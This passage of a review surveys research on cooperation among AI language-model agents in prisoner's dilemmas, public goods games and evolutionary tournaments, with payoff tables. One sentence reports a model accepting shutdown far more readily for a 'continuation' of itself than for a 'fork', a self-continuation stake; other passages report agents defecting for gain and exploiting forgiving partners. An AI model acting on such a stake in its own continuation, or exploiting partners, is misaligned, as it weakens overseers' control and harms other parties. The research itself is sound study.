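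Affonso gave every model the same kind of prompt, without a persona, so these results do not invalidate comparisons within that study, but they make it uncertain whether the ranking would hold under another prompt. In Han and colleagues' game, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated at least as often overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5 Nano almost always defected in Affonso's games. OpenAI may have reversed the decline in cooperation among its small models, or the personas and the interrogation story may have raised GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate. Testing both Nano models with several prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

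### Models released since mid-2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. A few studies have tested later versions of these models, or other recent models, in different situations.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) placed models in two simulated worlds over several trials. In one, apples grow only if someone does the unrewarding work of cleaning. In the other, picking apples too fast reduces future growth for everyone. In the cleaning world, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, kept cleaning and earned high returns, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In the harvesting world, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 did about as badly as a purely greedy player. The GPT and open models stripped the orchard early in every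 trial and did not improve with experience.

No model fully solved either dilemma, and the study finds that stronger models delay failure instead of avoiding it. Neither a model's size nor how new it is explains its rank in the cleaning task, where a 31-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-6-Sol. The small Qwen3.5-4B cleaned more in later trials, apparently because it took longer to learn how to make the tools rather than because it became more cooperative.

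*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna in groups facing a shared risk. Groups that combined Luna with Grok 4.20 did far better than those that combined it with Qwen3-235B. A single model's score would not show this dependence on the other members.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) examined why models cooperate by having each of GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 choose how to divide credits and tasks between itself and another model. In the basic version, the other model never learned of the choice, so generosity could not earn a reward. In another version, future partners could see a record of the dividing model's choices.

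GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous when their choices were public, which suggests they considered their reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to nearly every partner, and publicity generally made little difference. In a repeated game, the first two models might cooperate more when future rounds matter more, while Fable might cooperate whether or not it had anything to gain. Perrault and Wilder did not test this prediction, and they warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour.

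In one example from their own results, the prompt described the other model as either a "continuation" or a "fork" of GPT-5.6 Sol and was otherwise identical. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted being shut down so that a "continuation" could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork".

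## Changing partners and selection among agents

When the same two players stay together, the victim of a defection can punish it. If partners change, the victim may never meet the defector again, so the threat of punishment that sustains cooperation has to come from other players, who must first find out what happened. If they can't, every meeting is in effect a single round, no matter how long a player stays in the game.

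Users may also switch to an agent that they see earning more than the rest, which changes the partners that everyone meets. An agent that does well against generous partners may eventually find few of them left. A reciprocator that does badly among defectors may do well once there are enough other reciprocators. A model's earnings against today's opponents therefore don't reliably predict which models will be common later.

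### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark kept the models and dilemmas the same and changed the rules under which the players met. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who simultaneously decides whether to share the returns. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

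Under "repetition", the same players stayed together, with an 80% chance of another round, and saw the last three rounds. This continuation probability (δ = 0.8) is above the threshold at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation in all four dilemmas. The highest threshold is 0.625, in the trust game. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave the later ones less weight, instead of ending matches at random.

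Under "reputation", players got a new random partner every round. In the simpler version, they saw what had happened in their partner's last three rounds. The fuller version also showed them the records of the partner's former partners, and of those players' partners.

The other two mechanisms work even in a single round. A mediator is a third party that players can ask to move for them, following a plan the players know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If player B delegates, player A gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If B does not delegate, A does as well by delegating as by defecting.

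A contract changes the payoffs directly. For example, it could require a defector to give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperation becomes the better move whatever the other player does. The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which proposal to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation among selfish players, using the same idea as grim trigger. The players aim for an outcome that is better for all than an equilibrium of the single-round game, and fall back on that equilibrium if anyone deviates. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium with mediators and with contracts. They also do so with repetition or the fuller reputation record if δ is high enough.

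The simpler record guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. Suppose B has cheated someone, and A punishes B by defecting. A's next partner sees A's defection but not B's earlier defection that justified it, and may punish A. A player who expects this has less reason to punish anyone, so the threat of punishment becomes less credible. Cutting records off after three rounds, as the experiment did, also weakens the guarantee to a Nash equilibrium. As in the folk theorem, constant defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms.

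### What the models earned

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average payoff after the simulated selection described below.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
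| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not run |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not run |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most of the cooperation in single rounds came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which still cooperated about half the time in three of the dilemmas.

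In the prisoner's dilemma, these scores equal the cooperation rate, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the players' combined payoff. Changing partners therefore cut cooperation from 77% to about 40%, even though players could look up each other's recent behaviour. Repetition itself was much less effective in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

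The models had trouble using reputations. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. They mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of their written reasoning under reputation. The fuller record produced less cooperation than the simpler one, even though it can be used to tell punishment from cheating. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra information can become clutter, and that agents may need a shared rule for judging one another's records.

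A longer future did not increase cooperation either. With the simpler record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54% at a δ of 0.7 to 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9, whereas theory predicts a rise. These figures come from few repetitions, but they give no sign that the models took future rounds into account properly. In a stag hunt, the models earned at least 4.89 of a possible 5 points under both kinds of reputation, so they can coordinate with strangers when there is no temptation to defect.

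### How selection changes the result

Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate what would happen if users moved to the models that earned more. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and at every step share shifts toward the models that earn more against the current mix. With the researchers' settings, if one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 11% per step. A lead of 0.02 points, lasting all 1,000 steps, would multiply that ratio about sevenfold.

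In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defection is dominant, so defectors always spread. GPT-4o nearly disappeared, and the other models lost the points they had gained from its cooperation. The average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

Repetition changes which strategies earn more. The table gives the average points per round for the player in each row, using CoopEval's payoffs and a δ of 0.8.

| | Against grim trigger | Against always defect |
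|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Grim trigger earns more than always defect if over a quarter of the population plays it. Selection therefore moves a population that starts with 30% grim trigger players towards full cooperation, and one that starts with 20% towards full defection.

The six models leaned toward cooperation at the start. Selection raised the average score in repeated games from 0.59 to 0.99, with the largest gains in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where scores had been lowest. In the final populations, the two versions of Gemini earned the most on average, while GPT-4o and Qwen earned the least.

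Early success did not always last. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen began with the second-highest earnings but fell to second-lowest as the mix of models changed, and it was eventually outcompeted.

This simulation selects among six existing models whose behaviour stays fixed, and it doesn't train new ones. A developer who trained an agent to earn as much as possible might produce a strategy that none of the six used, such as one that exploits partners who forgive too easily. The score of 0.99 is therefore good evidence about users choosing among these models but weak evidence about developers competing to build better ones. Tewolde and colleagues leave the effect of purpose-built agents to future work. They also could not run the selection under reputation because they had no sensible way to set up the required comparison between models, so their favourable result does not cover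 changing partners.

### When the future is short

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied how likely the game was to continue. Their tournaments used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and usually began with 24 players: two copies of each of ten classic strategies and of each of two language models. Over five phases, every player played every other player, and strategies that earned more than average per move gained copies. The table shows the language models' cooperation rates.

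| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 75% | Not tested | 2% | Not tested | 96% |

The newer model from each developer cooperated more than the older one when the game was likely to continue. But when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated. That chance of ending means a δ of 0.25, which is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, so the final population hardly cooperated. The model that responded to its incentives again spread, this time by defecting.

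At a 25% chance of ending, the populations barely changed, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a balance between strategies. Their rounding to whole players may be part of the reason, since a strategy with two copies generally had to earn about 12% more or 13% less than average before its numbers changed.

In a separate tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku played mostly each other, and all three cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini still grew from 4 copies to 6, while GPT-4o mini shrank to 3. The researchers ran each condition only once, so these small changes could be due to chance.

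### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies rather than choose one move at a time. They prompted the models for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies. A model then turned the strategies into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

The researchers simulated selection with a Moran process. Each of 12 players had one of the three attitudes and drew a new strategy of that kind for every match. After everyone had played everyone else, the simulation picked a player with probability proportional to its earnings and replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of it. This continued until only one attitude was left. If attitude made no difference to earnings, each attitude's chance of being the last one left would equal its starting share of the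 population.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The next table shows how often aggressive players took over under the standard prompt. "Errors" means that 10% of moves flipped at random.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
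|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |

Aggression was at a disadvantage for every model, and in games without errors the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted it better than their predecessors. With GPT-4o, aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against each other, while cooperative ones earned 1.55 against them, so it was hard for cooperation to spread when most players were aggressive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies earned 1.00 against each other and cooperative ones earned 1.89 against them, so cooperation could spread even from a small minority.

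Errors removed much of this advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggressive players because an unexpected defection may be an accident, which makes retaliation harder to justify.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy also made aggression more successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, when aggressive strategies started in the majority, rewriting raised their takeover rate from 12% to 59%. However, the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 before, so a population they took over would be much better off than one taken over by the originals. Willis and colleagues likewise found with GPT-4o that aggressive strategies improved by cooperating more. How often "aggressive" players win is therefore a poor measure of how well the winners cooperate.

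The comparison between generations is also imperfect. GPT-5.4 Mini is a smaller product than GPT-4o, and the newer models mostly wrote their own programs, whereas in the original study GPT-4o wrote the programs for both models. Zúñiga Bolívar finds that which company developed a model is the best predictor of the outcome, though Google's two models differ substantially from each other.

The earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) covered only populations in which every agent used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most and GPT-4o least, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, so a developer's ranking may not last.

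### Large anonymous groups

These tournaments all matched agents in pairs, so each player knew who had defected. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose agents played in groups of 4 or 64. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. Agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Users then compared their results with those of randomly chosen users and tended to copy the model and instruction of anyone who had done better.

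In the larger groups, this copying led to populations dominated by selfish agents, with low payoffs for everyone. This is partly because each point contributed in the public goods game returns 0.5 points to the contributor in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also can't punish a free-rider individually. They can only stop contributing, which hurts cooperators too.

According to Zúñiga Bolívar, the work on large groups also found that newer models produced worse outcomes for society, which seems to conflict with the results for pairs. The studies differ in both selection rules and group size, and nobody has tested which difference explains the conflict.

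### Conditions for deployed agents

The theory of repeated games applies to deployed agents only if they can recognise each other, know something about past dealings, behave consistently over time and expect further rounds. Nobody appears to have measured how many agents meet these conditions, but the experiments indicate why each matters.

Agents can recognize each other only if their identities last. Payne and Alloui-Cros count recognition among the conditions for reciprocity that the biologist Robert Trivers set out in 1971. Recognition may be missing when many assistants share an online service and notice each other only because the service slows down. Willis and colleagues cite a real case in which AI crawlers competing for training data overloaded small code-hosting websites and took some offline. Crawlers in that position can do little to reward each other for restraint.

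An identity must also be hard to replace. In CoopEval's reputation setting, models defected at least 80% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they treated partners with no record better than those who had just cooperated. An agent that could change its name after each defection would have done well against them.

A language model that has no memory of earlier matches needs someone to supply the record, even when it meets an old partner. Tewolde gives the similar example of online marketplaces, which show buyers a seller's ratings. The record has to be accurate because later partners must use it to judge disputes they did not witness. CoopEval's results suggest that it should also be short and come with an agreed way of reading it.

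An agent's good record is of little use if the agent has since changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its predecessor gave almost identical results from an equal start without errors, but they differed more in the other conditions. Zúñiga Bolívar warns designers not to assume that a model's strategic behaviour carries over to the next version. In Affonso's tests, OpenAI's Mini models became far less cooperative within two generations. If a company updated its agent in this way, the agent could keep its good rating even though it had become less cooperative.

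Tewolde and colleagues call it crucial that players do not know when the repetition will end. A purchasing agent with a contract for exactly twelve deliveries does know, and several recent models defect in a known last round. Reputation could help here, because if future partners can see how the agent behaved in the last delivery, defecting may hurt its later deals.

Where these conditions are missing, agents could still use mediators or contracts, which do not depend on future rounds. But unlike repetition, these require someone to make sure that the mediator follows its plan or that the payments go through.
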